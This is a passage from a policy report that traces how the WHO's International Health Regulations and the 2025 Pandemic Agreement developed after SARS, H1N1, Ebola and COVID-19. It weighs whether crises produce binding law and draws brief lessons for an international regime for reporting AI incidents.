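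WHO sent governments a draft of the revised regulations in January 1998 and tested syndrome reporting in just over twenty countries until March 1999. Reporting syndromes was useful within a national surveillance system but unsuitable for binding international rules, so the revision had to start again with a different design.

Le Moli finds that the revision was not a priority for WHO in 1999 and 2000, when its main legal project was a treaty on tobacco, and that it gained no traction until SARS. This is a fair description of the politics, but drafting had picked up again before the outbreak. In 2001 WHO hired the Swedish Institute for Infectious Disease Control to work out criteria for an international emergency. An expert meeting in January 2002 reduced a long list of candidate criteria to a usable tool, and *Global Crises* set out the whole scheme that May.

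Governments showed less interest than the drafters did. In January 2002 WHO asked every member state to name a contact point for the regulations, and by May only 57 of about 190 had replied. WHO's *Revision of the International Health Regulations* (2003), a staff report dated 24 March, lists six governments, including China's, that had sent written comments on the proposals.

The same report contains the strongest evidence against crediting SARS with the new regulations. In January 2003, two months before the first global alert about SARS, WHO's staff presented the organisation's Executive Board with a plan to have the regulations ready for the World Health Assembly of 2005. The Assembly adopted them on 23 May 2005, on schedule.

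### What the outbreak added

SARS did a good deal to turn a date in a staff plan into a commitment from governments. On 28 May 2003, with the outbreak still under way, the Assembly passed a resolution with the same title as the March report, WHO's *Revision of the International Health Regulations* (2003). It called the existing rules inadequate, urged members to give the revision high priority and set up a working group of governments to settle the text. But in April 2004, WHO and US health officials told GAO that they expected the talks to run past 2005. Since they doubted the timetable even after SARS, the talks would probably have taken years longer without it.

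SARS also strengthened the case for using unofficial sources, though the evidence is mixed. WHO had used the Canadian network since 1997, and roughly 40 per cent of the 200 or so outbreaks it dealt with each year came to light that way. In November 2002 WHO received two separate unofficial reports within a fortnight of the first known case. It did not warn the world until the following March, partly because scientists did not know what the disease was and partly because China disclosed so little. WHO could start an inquiry on the basis of rumours, but it had no way to obtain more information if the answer was unhelpful.

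The third contribution was the precedent of WHO acting without a government's permission. The May resolution asked the Director-General to take unofficial reports into account and, after informing the government concerned, to alert other countries to serious threats. It also asked for WHO teams to conduct on-the-spot studies with national authorities. Such resolutions do not bind states, but WHO's *Key step forward on International Health Rules* (2003), a statement issued the same day, describes this one as confirming an authority that WHO already had. Le Moli similarly sees the 2005 regulations as putting into law what WHO had been doing without a clear legal basis.

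SARS probably also changed governments' calculations. India's experience in 1994 had taught them that a publicly known outbreak could be ruinous. In 2003 China tried to conceal its outbreak, and the Asian Development Bank put China's losses at $6.1 billion. The two countries' losses are not strictly comparable, but they made it much harder to argue that concealment protects trade. WHO officials told GAO that the damage to China served as a warning to other countries.

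The outbreak may also have narrowed the reform. Le Moli argues that SARS drew attention toward containing diseases after they appear and away from preventing viruses from passing from animals to people. The May resolution mentioned the role of animals, but the 2005 regulations created no system for preventing such transmission. In 76 documents from the revision, Le Moli finds no sign that anyone deliberately left prevention out. The negotiators seem to have kept their existing view of the problem, and a crisis caused by late warning gave them little reason to question it.

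### What states agreed in 2005

Comparing the text of 2005 with WHO's outline of May 2002 is the most direct way to see what changed after SARS.

| Subject | WHO's outline, May 2002 | Regulations adopted in May 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| What states report | Any emergency of international concern, with no fixed list | Any event that may be such an emergency, and four diseases in every case |
| Test for reporting | Draft decision tree with four criteria | Decision tree with four questions |
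| Unofficial reports | WHO may use them; states must answer requests for verification | The same, with 24 hours for a first reply |
| Doubtful events | States may notify WHO provisionally and in confidence | States may consult WHO in confidence |
| WHO's recommended measures | States must apply them | States may decline them |
| National capacities | Minimum requirements, perhaps with a grace period | Minimum requirements within five years, with possible extensions |
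| Disputes | Assisted talks and an arbitration committee | Negotiation, mediation or voluntary arbitration |

Most of the scheme existed before SARS. Where the 2005 text differs from the earlier one, it is usually more precise, but it is weaker on the point that mattered most to governments. In 2002, WHO's staff listed applying its recommended measures among member states' core duties, but by 2005 those measures had become non-binding advice.

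A January 2004 draft also omitted the old requirement that a government consent before WHO investigates on its territory. A senior WHO official told GAO that the drafters had deliberately left the matter vague because members would want to debate it. The final text still lets a government refuse, so even under the new rules China could have kept the WHO team out of Guangdong in February 2003.

The reporting duty is much stronger than before. The regulations cover any illness that could seriously harm people, whatever its origin, so illness caused by a chemical leak or a radiation accident can qualify. National authorities have up to 48 hours to assess an urgent report and then 24 hours to notify the WHO, so a government can lawfully take about three days after a report reaches the capital.

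A state must also tell WHO, within 24 hours where practicable, if it finds evidence of a health risk abroad that could spread, such as a sick traveller arriving from another country. WHO can then learn of an outbreak even if the country of origin does not report it. Had this rule been in force during SARS, Vietnam, Singapore and Canada would each have had to report the patients who had come from Hong Kong, and WHO could have linked the cases.

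WHO's recommendations during an international emergency, for example on screening passengers or isolating patients, lapse after three months unless WHO renews them. The state concerned can put its case to the expert committee before the Director-General decides, which partly addresses the complaints from Canada and Hong Kong. Countries may go further than WHO advises, but they must have scientific grounds, and they must explain their reasons if their measures seriously disrupt travel or trade.

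The regulations also require every state to build core capacities, the basic ability to detect, assess, report and respond to outbreaks, including at ports and airports. They came into force on 15 June 2007 and gave states until June 2012 to build these capacities, though a state could obtain up to four more years. They provided no fund for this work, although US and WHO officials had warned GAO that many developing countries lacked even rudimentary public health systems.

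The regulations included no sanctions, so WHO officials hoped that powerful countries and trading partners would pressure governments that broke the rules.

### Deciding what to report

Annex 2 of the regulations is a flow chart for deciding which events a state must report to WHO. Four diseases are serious enough that a state must report even a single confirmed case without further analysis: smallpox, polio caused by wild poliovirus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS.

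For everything else they work through four questions:

1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

The state must notify if any two answers are "yes". With fewer, it has no duty yet, but officials should ask the questions again as they learn more. For some diseases that have spread across borders before, including Ebola and West Nile fever, officials must always ask the questions. Cholera, pneumonic plague and yellow fever are now in this group, so the diseases that once made up the whole list no longer require automatic notification.

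The annex combines a list of diseases with a set of questions, which looks like a compromise. In 2002 WHO had argued that any list of diseases could be obsolete the day after it was printed. The United States supported using criteria but also strongly wanted a list of known dangerous diseases.

*Global Crises* explained the fourth question by arguing that a country facing trade restrictions has the most to gain from WHO's involvement, since WHO can tell other governments which measures are justified and which are excessive. The question can seem odd at first because fear of such restrictions is the usual reason for hiding an outbreak.

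Suppose the test had applied in Guangdong on 23 January 2003, when SARS was still an unnamed pneumonia and on no list of diseases. Hospital staff were falling seriously ill after treating patients, and the annex lists infections among health workers as a sign of serious impact, so the answer to the first question is yes. The second answer is also yes, because nobody knew the cause, which the annex treats as a reason to call an event unusual. Two yes answers require the state to notify. The third answer would very likely have been yes as well, given the heavy traffic between Guangdong and Hong Kong, and India's experience would have supported a yes to the fourth.

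If the province had passed its report to Beijing that day, and the government had taken the full three days, WHO would have received a notification by 26 January, sixteen days before China reported anything and almost four weeks before the doctor from Guangdong reached the Metropole Hotel.

On 16 November 2002, the same questions would have given a different result. Doctors had one patient with atypical pneumonia, which was fairly common in the region, and no reason to suspect a new disease. They would not have answered yes to either of the first two questions, and nothing suggested a risk to other countries.

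The answers to the annex's four questions changed at some point between those dates, and officials who wanted to wait could have argued for weeks that the pneumonia was not unusual. Each government assesses its own outbreak, and nobody checks its answers unless WHO hears of the event from someone else. Still, an official can answer the four questions in a day, which makes them much better than a general duty to report anything important. The annex is therefore an obvious model for a duty to report AI incidents.

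### How much of the reform SARS caused

SARS supplied the political will to adopt the 2005 regulations, though it did not produce the ideas in them, and the target date was set before the first alert. Most governments had not named a contact point before the outbreak, but two years later they adopted the regulations on time. WHO's *Review and approval of proposed amendments to the International Health Regulations* (2005), a draft that the chair of the negotiations circulated that January, says that a very large number of member states had asked for it. They probably would not have been so eager without SARS.

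Some of this eagerness had other causes. Fear of bioterrorism was already high, and officials from the G7 countries had discussed an early version of the decision tree at a meeting on biological attacks in March 2002. Avian influenza broke out in Asia in early 2004, just as governments began discussing the draft. SARS was the largest of these pressures, but it is impossible to say how far the revision would have gone without it.

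The case supports the Chatham House advice to have a text ready before a crisis, provided someone has tested it. If SARS had struck in 1998, the available draft would have been the one that relied on syndromes, and governments in a hurry might well have adopted it before the field trial showed that it did not work. The opt-out procedure also spared most governments a long ratification of the 2005 regulations, an advantage that a new AI treaty would lack.

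## What changed after H1N1 and Ebola, and what did not

WHO declared its first international emergency under the 2005 International Health Regulations in April 2009, over a new H1N1 influenza virus, and declared another in August 2014 over Ebola in West Africa. Expert committees examined both responses at length and found serious failures, but neither inquiry led governments to rewrite the regulations or negotiate a new treaty. Both cases reasonably support the view of Soares and others who expect warning shots to change little.

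### H1N1 and the charge of a false alarm

Health authorities had spent years preparing for H5N1 bird flu, which seldom infects people but had killed about 60 per cent of those with confirmed infections, so they expected a pandemic to be deadly. The first reports of H1N1 did little to reassure them. Among 899 patients in Mexican hospitals between late March and 1 June 2009, 58 became critically ill, and 41 per cent of those died. In August, scientific advisers to the US president described a possible scenario in which 30,000 to 90,000 Americans would die.

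Those figures turned out to be about five times too high. Most people who caught the virus did not need hospital care, but 87 per cent of those who died were under 65, and children were seven times as likely to die as in a typical flu season. By then governments had bought large amounts of vaccine. IP-Watch's *Committee Examines Undue Influence, Coordination in WHO Avian Flu Response* (2010) describes rich countries disposing of surplus doses while poorer ones still had too few.

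Critics accused WHO of exaggerating the danger of H1N1, and some alleged that it had done so to enrich vaccine makers. Their suspicions had some basis. Certain governments had signed advance vaccine contracts that took effect once WHO announced "Phase 6", the top step of its pandemic scale. WHO kept the names of its emergency committee secret until the pandemic was over, when it revealed that five members and an adviser had declared potential conflicts of interest. It had also quietly edited web pages to match an official definition of a pandemic based only on spread. One of those pages had described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness".

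The review committee read internal documents and interviewed WHO staff, advisers and companies. Its report, *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions or tried to. It also found that WHO had delayed announcing Phase 6 until the virus was undeniably spreading in several regions, the opposite of what the critics alleged. Some caution is reasonable because WHO's Director-General had convened the committee, but the critics had no direct evidence for their claims. The committee did fault WHO for its secrecy, its handling of conflicts of interest and its failure to give a consistent measure of the pandemic's severity.

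The committee's warning that the world was "ill-prepared to respond to a severe influenza pandemic" got less attention. Of the 128 states that answered a WHO questionnaire, only about 10 per cent had fully built the capacities that the IHR required by 2012. The committee called the lack of enforceable sanctions the most important structural weakness of the IHR, but none of its 15 recommendations asked for sanctions. It wanted states to carry out the existing rules, and to create a reserve workforce of experts and an emergency fund of at least $100 million. According to WHO's *Role of the IHR in the H1N1 Outbreak and Response*, the Assembly urged members to support all 15 recommendations. In 2011, it also adopted a non-binding framework for sharing influenza viruses and vaccines.

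### Ebola and the five-month delay

The West African epidemic began in December 2013. WHO's office in Guinea filed its first formal report on 13 March 2014, and by the end of the month the virus had reached Sierra Leone and Liberia. WHO sent teams, and on 8 April it told the press that this was one of the most challenging Ebola outbreaks it had ever faced. Official statements then became more hopeful. WHO's regional director for Africa expected to contain the epidemic soon, and in May Guinea's health minister spoke of "encouraging results".

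On 23 July tests confirmed that a traveller had flown to Nigeria with Ebola. Two days later WHO's Director-General, Margaret Chan, called for an emergency committee, and on 8 August she declared an international emergency, 148 days after the first formal report. She ended the emergency on 29 March 2016, according to WHO's *Ebola Virus Disease in West Africa (2014-2015) IHR Emergency Committee*.

WHO defended the timing by saying that Nigeria was the first country outside a single "epidemiological zone" formed by the other three. This is hard to accept because the test under the IHR is whether a disease puts other states at risk, and Ebola had crossed two borders by the end of March. The second review committee makes much the same point in its report, published in WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2016).

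The official count of about 11,300 Ebola deaths leaves out much of the damage. One analysis estimated that more than 10,000 other people died of malaria, HIV/AIDS and tuberculosis because they could not get ordinary care, and the World Bank put the three countries' lost output at $2.2 billion. Moon, Leigh and colleagues judge in *Post-Ebola reforms* that better preparation and a faster, better-coordinated response could have prevented most of the Ebola deaths.

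The fullest account of the delay comes from the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), a group of outside experts appointed at the request of WHO's Executive Board. Earlier Ebola outbreaks had been small, which misled almost everyone about this one. Surveillance was poor, families hid cases, and national authorities sometimes denied them. Experienced WHO staff sent warnings from the field, but these either did not reach senior leaders or did not convince them. The leaders were reluctant to challenge governments, worried that an alarm would cause economic harm, and remembered the criticism over H1N1.

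### Why governments left the rules alone

WHO considered amending the IHR after Ebola. Chan said in a speech that she had asked the second review committee to advise on possible amendments. The interim panel thought the IHR needed strengthening and asked the committee to consider an intermediate level of alert, rewards for prompt reporting, and sanctions for unjustified conduct such as the travel and trade bans that many governments had imposed on the affected countries. But the committee's first recommendation was to "implement rather than amend the IHR".

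The committee mainly argued that most states broke the rules because they lacked money, staff and understanding, which new wording would not supply. By the June 2012 deadline, only 42 of 193 states said they had the required capacities, and by November 2015 only 65 had said so. The committee considered sanctions "inappropriate and of little value".

That is a good argument against punishing Liberia for having too few laboratories, but a much weaker one against punishing a government that could comply and chose not to. It also does little to fix the alarm, since the IHR provide only for an emergency or no emergency. The committee proposed an intermediate "International Public Health Alert" and believed WHO could introduce it without an amendment. When experts discussed the question in early 2020, WHO's former legal counsel, Gian Luca Burci, disagreed. He argues in Health Policy Watch's *Laws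 Governing Global Health Emergencies Need Reform, Experts Say* that the text makes the alarm a yes-or-no decision, so changing that may require an amendment. The legal scholar Lawrence Gostin replied that populist governments might use a renegotiation to weaken the IHR.

Fidler (2015), in *Ebola Report Misses Mark on International Health Regulations*, had already complained that the interim panel did not adequately address the governance problems Ebola exposed. So experts disagreed about whether the text of the regulations was sound. But governments had an official report recommending no change, which was also the easiest course.

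The five conditions for agreement described earlier explain part of this. H1N1 reached almost every country, but the harm was milder than expected and many people thought WHO had overreacted. Ebola was far deadlier, but nearly all its victims lived in three poor countries with little diplomatic influence, and seven others had only small numbers of cases. Governments did not have a finished draft for either outbreak, whereas they nearly had one when SARS struck.

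A simpler explanation is that existing law had already filled the most obvious gap, which also fits the aftermath of the Fukushima accident. It is difficult to argue for new obligations when most states haven't met their existing ones.

### What they built instead

Reviewers had published more than 40 studies of the Ebola response by December 2016. Moon and colleagues compared seven of the broadest and found that their recommendations were largely the same. Three of the resulting reforms matter most for this report.

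| Reform | What it does | Support by December 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| WHO's emergencies programme | Combines WHO's outbreak and humanitarian work, with an independent oversight committee | About 41 per cent of the $1.24 billion WHO had requested for the programme and current emergencies |
| Contingency fund | Pays for WHO's first response to an emergency, at the Director-General's discretion | $31.5 million of a $100 million target |
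| External evaluations | Send outside experts to assess whether a country can detect, report and control outbreaks | 34 countries assessed and 31 scheduled for 2017 |

The emergencies programme soon responded to yellow fever in Angola, cholera in Haiti and the Zika outbreak. WHO also had about 75 medical teams on standby. Members fund the programme and the contingency fund largely through voluntary contributions, so neither is guaranteed money for the next year.

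The case for outside evaluation was strong. States had been assessing their own compliance, and when WHO's Eastern Mediterranean office sent evaluators to nearly all the countries in its region in late 2014, many that had reported meeting their obligations had major gaps. But the new outside evaluations are voluntary, so a government that expects a poor result can decline. At the end of 2016, 129 countries had not scheduled one.

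Several other proposals were not carried out. In 2015 governments refused to raise their dues by 5 per cent, although this would have lifted the guaranteed share of WHO's budget only from about 20 to 21 per cent. They created no sanctions. Reviewers had also asked for a freedom-of-information policy and an inspector general, but WHO had begun no major institutional reform by the end of 2016. In early 2020 WHO was still planning to convene experts on the intermediate alert. Governments added a higher alarm, the pandemic emergency, in 2024, but it does not provide an earlier warning.

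### Panic and neglect

People in global health often describe a cycle of panic and neglect, in which governments spend freely during an outbreak and lose interest once it ends. The years between H1N1 and Ebola fit this pattern well. The 2011 committee asked for a $100 million emergency fund, but the Assembly did not agree to create one until May 2015, after Ebola had killed thousands. Budget cuts between 2011 and 2013 considerably reduced the emergency staff of WHO's Africa office, leaving fewer than ten people to cover the whole region. Four people at headquarters did the core work of watching for outbreaks worldwide.

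The second review committee concluded that six of the 15 recommendations from 2011 might have reduced the impact of Ebola if WHO and its members had fully carried them out. Nearly five years after the recommendations were made, they had only partly carried out four of the six.

The way members pay for WHO makes the cycle worse. Dues, which WHO can spend as it sees fit, supplied less than a quarter of its budget. The rest came from donors, who mostly earmarked it for their own purposes, and few donors give money to prepare for a disease that has not yet appeared. Members had also frozen their dues for years. According to the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel, WHO's resources lost a third of their purchasing power after 2000, while its members' own spending on health rose by about 25 per cent.

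Prevention looks cheap compared with outbreaks. Moon and colleagues cite an estimate of $3.4 billion a year to give every country adequate capacities, against expected pandemic losses of $60 billion to $570 billion a year. But the country that pays gets only a fraction of the benefit, and voters do not notice outbreaks that were prevented. After Ebola, the United States announced $1 billion for 31 countries and South Korea announced $100 million for 13, both as one-time commitments. When Zika arrived, American politicians took seven months to agree on funding, and health officials had to use money meant for Ebola.

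Planning was slow too. In March 2016, the second committee warned that the momentum from Ebola would probably be short-lived and asked for a global strategic plan. That August, African health ministers received the WHO Regional Committee for Africa's *Draft Global Implementation Plan for the Recommendations of the Review Committee* (2016). The Assembly considered another draft in 2017 and requested a further one. It welcomed a five-year plan in 2018, according to WHO's *Role of the IHR in the Ebola Outbreak and Response*.

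By January 2017, a new coalition to develop vaccines against epidemic diseases had raised $460 million, nearly fifteen times what the contingency fund had received. Donors seem more willing to fund a product than staff on standby for emergencies.

### How one mistake encourages the other

WHO has to decide whether to raise an alarm before it knows how bad an outbreak will be. A simple model shows why criticism of the last decision affects the next. Let *p* be the probability that an outbreak becomes a serious emergency, *F* the harm from a false alarm and *L* the harm from a late one. Waiting is worse on average when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, so WHO should raise an alarm once *p* exceeds *F* / (*F* + *L*).

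If a late alarm does ten times as much harm as a false one, the threshold is one in eleven, or about 9 per cent. Alarms sounded at that threshold will prove unnecessary ten times out of eleven, so a sensible system produces many false alarms. The public will be tempted to treat each one as a blunder. If the resulting criticism makes a false alarm seem three times as harmful to the officials responsible, their threshold rises to 23 per cent, although the danger to everyone else is the same. A late alarm that leads to thousands of deaths pushes the threshold back down. Any body that had to warn governments about AI incidents would face the same pressures.

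Chan led WHO through both outbreaks, so she was blamed for the alarm over H1N1 and then had to decide whether to raise one over Ebola. The interim panel lists the earlier criticism among the reasons for the Ebola delay but does not estimate how much it mattered. WHO's next decisions give mixed evidence that criticism of one response influences the next. In February 2016 it declared an international emergency over birth defects associated with Zika before scientists had established that the virus caused them. But when Ebola struck the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018, WHO waited almost a year to declare an emergency, and its emergency committee advised against doing so three times.

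One remedy is to make a false alarm less harmful. George and Sadat, in *Conclusions and Recommendations of the Project on the World Health Organization*, argue that a yes-or-no alarm makes governments and WHO hesitate because a declaration can do serious economic harm. They argue that lower levels of alert would encourage earlier reporting. These intermediate alerts would need clear instructions, or other governments might close their borders anyway. The H1N1 committee also had the useful idea of reporting severity separately from spread. WHO could then have told the public in 2009 that the virus was widespread but, so far, mostly mild.

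### Whether the institutions mattered more than the text

The post-Ebola reforms made practical changes that a count of treaties misses. A fund that can pay for doctors this week is more useful to a country with an outbreak than a stronger duty to cooperate. But the new programme still needed governments to report outbreaks and admit its staff, and the IHR gave WHO no more power to insist on either than it had in 2014.

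The Congolese Ebola epidemic of 2018 to 2020 is the closest available test of the reforms. It involved the same virus as the West African epidemic and took place partly in a war zone, yet it killed about 2,300 people, roughly a fifth of the West African toll. The new institutions may have helped, but health workers also had an effective vaccine by then, and Congo had far more experience with Ebola than Guinea did, so it is impossible to say how much of the credit belongs to WHO.

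Comparing many outbreaks of similar diseases before and after 2016 would give better evidence. The most useful measure would be the number of days between the first report and the arrival of a properly funded team. It would also help to know whether countries that did well in outside evaluations contained outbreaks sooner than countries with similar incomes that did badly. If response times fell even for outbreaks that caused no alarm in rich countries, the institutional reforms worked without new law. The sceptics are closer to the truth if response times fell only when donors were already alarmed. If teams arrived quickly but governments still concealed cases, better institutions were not enough.

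COVID-19 tested the reforms on a much larger scale. In *Post-covid reforms*, Bezruki and Moon reviewed which reforms governments had and had not carried out after Ebola. They doubt that another round will leave the world fully prepared, and they recommend strong monitoring and flexible arrangements because reformers tend to design for the emergency they have just been through.

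## What COVID-19 added to international health law

After H1N1 and Ebola, expert reviewers mostly advised governments to carry out the rules they already had. In response to COVID-19, governments sought new rules. About two years after the first cases, they set up a body to negotiate a treaty, and a few months later they also agreed to amend the IHR.

### Why there were two tracks

Klafki (2024), in *Post-Pandemic Reform Discussions in International Health Law*, groups the complaints about the COVID-19 response into four:

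- WHO raised the alarm late, partly because China was slow to report.
- Most countries restricted travel and trade far more than WHO advised, and did not give reasons.
- Only a third of states had built the core capacities that the IHR required.
- Poorer countries went short of vaccines, treatments and protective equipment.

The IHR already covered the subjects of the first three complaints, so amending the IHR was the obvious remedy, and the opt-out procedure seemed likely to make amendment fairly quick. An independent panel that the World Health Assembly had requested in May 2020 concluded that the IHR "serve to constrain rather than facilitate rapid action".

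The fourth complaint was harder to address through regulations, because it was unclear whether the Assembly's limited power to make them extended to sharing vaccines. A treaty would avoid that doubt, and since it would bind only the states that joined, negotiators could hope for bigger commitments. Charles Michel, then president of the European Council, had proposed one in December 2020, and the independent panel also wanted a new convention. The treaty was meant to cover preventing outbreaks that start in animals, spreading vaccine production to more regions, and exchanging pathogen samples for a share of the resulting medicines.

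The new agreement and the IHR amendments overlapped. For a long time negotiators kept open the option of adopting the agreement as regulations, and the amendments also came to cover access to medicines. Negotiating both at once probably helped keep all countries involved. Rich countries mainly wanted faster reporting and better surveillance abroad, while poorer countries wanted money, vaccines and some protection from travel bans. After South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, for example, other countries restricted travel from the region.

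### The 2024 amendments to the IHR

Sixteen states, four of them acting for regional groups, proposed more than 300 amendments. According to Phelan and Gostin, the talks were close to collapse when the Assembly adopted a package on 1 June 2024, the last day of its session. The amendments came into force on 19 September 2025, except in states that had rejected them.

WHO declared an international emergency over COVID-19 on 30 January 2020, but many governments did too little in response. On 11 March its Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, called the outbreak a pandemic. Newspapers reported this as a formal declaration, although the IHR gave WHO no power to declare a pandemic. Governments evidently paid more attention to the word "pandemic" than to the emergency declaration, so the IHR amendments let WHO declare a "pandemic emergency".

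A pandemic emergency is an international emergency, caused by a communicable disease, that meets four conditions. The disease must be spreading widely in several states, exceeding what their health systems can handle, and causing substantial social or economic disruption. It must also require a rapid international response that involves all parts of government and society. A high risk is enough for the first three conditions, so the Director-General can declare a pandemic emergency before hospitals are full.

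Klafki points out that the new level gives WHO no extra powers and carries no stated extra duties. That would change if the Pandemic Agreement came into force, because vaccine makers in its sharing system would have to offer WHO a target of 20 per cent of their output during a pandemic emergency. This could revive suspicions of commercial motive like those that followed the H1N1 alarm.

**National authorities.** Each state must name a National IHR Authority to coordinate how it carries out the rules, in addition to its existing contact point for WHO. One office can do both jobs. Some critics consider the new authority redundant. It probably helps mainly by making someone in each government answerable for building capacities, a duty many states had neglected.

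Officials must now always apply the four questions in Annex 2's decision instrument to clusters of severe acute respiratory disease with an unknown or novel cause. SARS and COVID-19 both fitted that description in their first weeks. But a state does not have to notify WHO of every such cluster, and Phelan and Gostin think these events would probably have triggered an assessment under the old text too.

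**Equity and finance.** States must now carry out the IHR in a way that promotes "equity and solidarity". During an emergency, WHO has to assess which medical products countries need, help distribute them and work to remove barriers to access. Phelan and Gostin count this among the most transformative amendments. However, most of the new tasks fall on WHO, which does not make or own the vaccines. Governments, which can buy up supplies or block exports, have to cooperate only as far as their laws and resources allow.

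The amendments also create a Coordinating Financial Mechanism to study what countries need, identify possible donors and help governments apply for money. Nobody has promised to put money into it.

All states bound by the amendments can sit on the new implementation committee, which must meet at least once every two years and has a subcommittee that gives technical advice. Its first meeting was due to begin on 31 August 2026, nearly a year after the amendments took effect. Six weeks earlier, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) noted that nobody had yet produced draft terms of reference. The drafts that followed describe the committee's work as "collaboration and peer-learning". Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar (2026), writing for the advocacy group Third World Network, argue that these drafts would weaken states' oversight of both the rules and WHO's staff.

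### How the Pandemic Agreement came about

At a special session in December 2021, the Assembly set up an Intergovernmental Negotiating Body to write the treaty. It later expected a text by its meeting in May 2024, but the negotiators missed that deadline. In the draft that WHO circulated just before the meeting, green highlighting marked passages on which delegates had reached initial agreement, yellow marked those on which their views had begun to converge, and the rest had neither colour. Even the green passages were provisional, because delegates were working on the principle that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed".

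On 1 June 2024, the day it adopted the IHR amendments, the Assembly gave negotiators up to another year to complete the pandemic agreement. They finished on 16 April 2025, after 13 formal rounds. A committee of the Assembly approved the text on 19 May by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, according to IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* (2025). Italy, Poland and Russia were among the abstainers, whose reasons included national sovereignty and a belief that there was no real consensus. The United States, which had pulled out of the negotiations that January, did not vote.

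The full Assembly adopted the agreement by consensus the next day, as WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025) records. Consensus here means that no government formally objected. Nearly 60 of WHO's 194 members had not cast a vote in committee.

The Pandemic Agreement needs 60 ratifications to come into force. States cannot yet sign it because the annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits from them is unfinished. Governments now hope to have the annex ready for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

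### Which duties are firm

Most duties in the adopted text (WHO, 2025) begin with the binding word "shall", but the words that follow often leave the decision to each state.

| What each party would have to do | How firm the duty is |
|---|---|
| Monitor its own preparedness and periodically look for gaps | Firm |
| Strengthen the authority that approves vaccines and medicines | Firm |
| Report periodically on how it carries out the agreement | Firm, subject to laws on confidentiality |
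| Adopt a policy on including access terms in publicly funded research contracts | Firm, but each state chooses the terms |
| Make and carry out plans for prevention and surveillance | Qualified: "subject to the availability of resources" |
| Address the causes of diseases that spread from animals | Qualified: "as appropriate" |
| Promote the transfer of vaccine technology to poorer countries | Qualified: "as appropriate" and "as mutually agreed" |
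| Maintain or increase its spending on preparedness | Qualified: subject to national law and available resources |
| Publish the terms of its vaccine purchases | Weak: "shall endeavour, as appropriate" |
| Set aside some of its vaccines, tests or treatments for countries in need | Weak: "shall consider" doing so, or making other arrangements |
| Avoid excessive national stockpiles in a pandemic emergency | Weak: "should" |

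The firm duties mostly concern what a government does at home, and many governments already do these things. The wording is weaker where one country would have to give something to another. A footnote defines "as mutually agreed" as "willingly undertaken", so a company that refuses to share its technology does not put its government in breach. A government that "shall consider" sharing doses could comply and still keep every dose.

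Some of the qualifications are reasonable. A country that cannot pay its nurses will not build a national laboratory network just because a treaty requires one. International human rights law has long allowed for limited resources, but states are still expected to make progress and not go backwards. Phelan and Gostin want the IHR amendments to be read the same way where states promise to "maintain or increase" funding. The agreement also contains those words, and it calls for states to strengthen surveillance "progressively", so some of its softer duties may have a little force.

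### What negotiators dropped

In 2021, the independent panel recommended that WHO be able to investigate dangerous pathogens in any country, with access to the relevant sites at short notice. Governments did not put this power in either text, so WHO still needs a state's permission.

**Compliance.** In January 2022 the United States proposed a package of IHR amendments that included a compliance committee. Of these, the Assembly adopted only the shorter deadlines for future amendments that year. The committee that governments accepted in 2024 helps states carry out the rules but does not judge whether they have broken them. Its article was the last part of the 2024 package to be settled. Phelan and Gostin attribute governments' reluctance to worries about sovereignty, the wider political climate and the concurrent treaty talks. That last reason suggests a drawback of holding two negotiations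 at once, since a government could hold back a concession in one to use it in the other.

The treaty is no stricter, since its implementation mechanism must be "non-adversarial" and "non-punitive" and can make only non-binding recommendations. Two states in a dispute can go to arbitration only if both agree in writing. The parties are to approve the mechanism at their second meeting, and the first need not take place until a year after the treaty comes into force. On the current timetable, the mechanism is unlikely to exist before the end of the decade.

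Neither text contains sanctions. Negotiators instead added a clause to the treaty stating that it gives WHO no authority to order lockdowns, vaccination mandates or travel bans.

Poorer countries lost some of their main demands as well. They had wanted WHO's advice against excessive travel bans to carry more legal force, but it is still not binding. Klafki expects excessive restrictions again in the next outbreak, which would make governments less willing to report outbreaks. The May 2024 draft of the treaty would also have set aside 10 to 15 per cent of vaccine production for WHO during an international emergency short of a pandemic emergency. The final text has only unspecified "options" for access in that case.

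### Whether the largest shock produced the strongest law

COVID-19 was by far the largest of the four shocks. WHO estimates that the pandemic directly or indirectly caused almost 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone (cited in Klafki), roughly 19,000 times the SARS death toll.

No reform agreed after COVID-19 restricts what governments can lawfully do as much as the 2005 International Health Regulations (IHR) did. In 2002 a government could lawfully say nothing to WHO about a deadly new pneumonia. The 2005 regulations made that silence unlawful once they were in force. The basic duty to notify has not changed since, and a state that fully obeyed the IHR in 2019 would have to change fairly little to obey the amended version.

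COVID-19 was the largest shock, but it did not produce the strongest law, at least if strength means binding governments to do things they would rather not do. The new law is broader, because the amendments and the treaty together cover access to vaccines, financing and preventing diseases from spreading from animals to people. The 2005 regulations had very little on these subjects.

Part of the explanation must be that the reform after SARS had already filled the most obvious gap, without requiring much of most governments. After COVID-19, governments faced harder questions, such as who pays for laboratories in poor countries and who gets the first vaccines. A bigger disaster doesn't necessarily make these easier to settle. Every government wants to be warned about an outbreak, but when vaccines are scarce, each dose a government sends abroad is one its own voters don't get. This is a problem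 for the Chatham House argument that a severe enough crisis brings governments' interests together. COVID-19 seems to have brought them together on warnings much more than on sharing.

Supporters of the agreement reply that getting so many governments to agree was itself the achievement. Tedros called it "a victory for public health, science and multilateral action", in a statement carried by PAHO (2025), WHO's regional office for the Americas. No country voted against the text, even though the United States had begun to leave WHO. A virus can spread from any country, so a modest treaty with nearly universal membership could be worth more than a strict one with thirty members. Governments can also tighten a weak treaty later, as they did with the Montreal Protocol. The Pandemic Agreement allows amendments and additional protocols. Its parties can also choose an opt-out procedure for technical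 annexes, under which an annex would bind every party that did not object within six months.

This reply works better for the IHR amendments than for the treaty, because the amendments are already law in most of the world. Phelan and Gostin argue that the amendments also settled the old doubt about the Assembly's powers, because governments used them to regulate access to medical products and so accepted that the opt-out procedure can cover that subject. A future reform could therefore use the opt-out procedure, which is faster.

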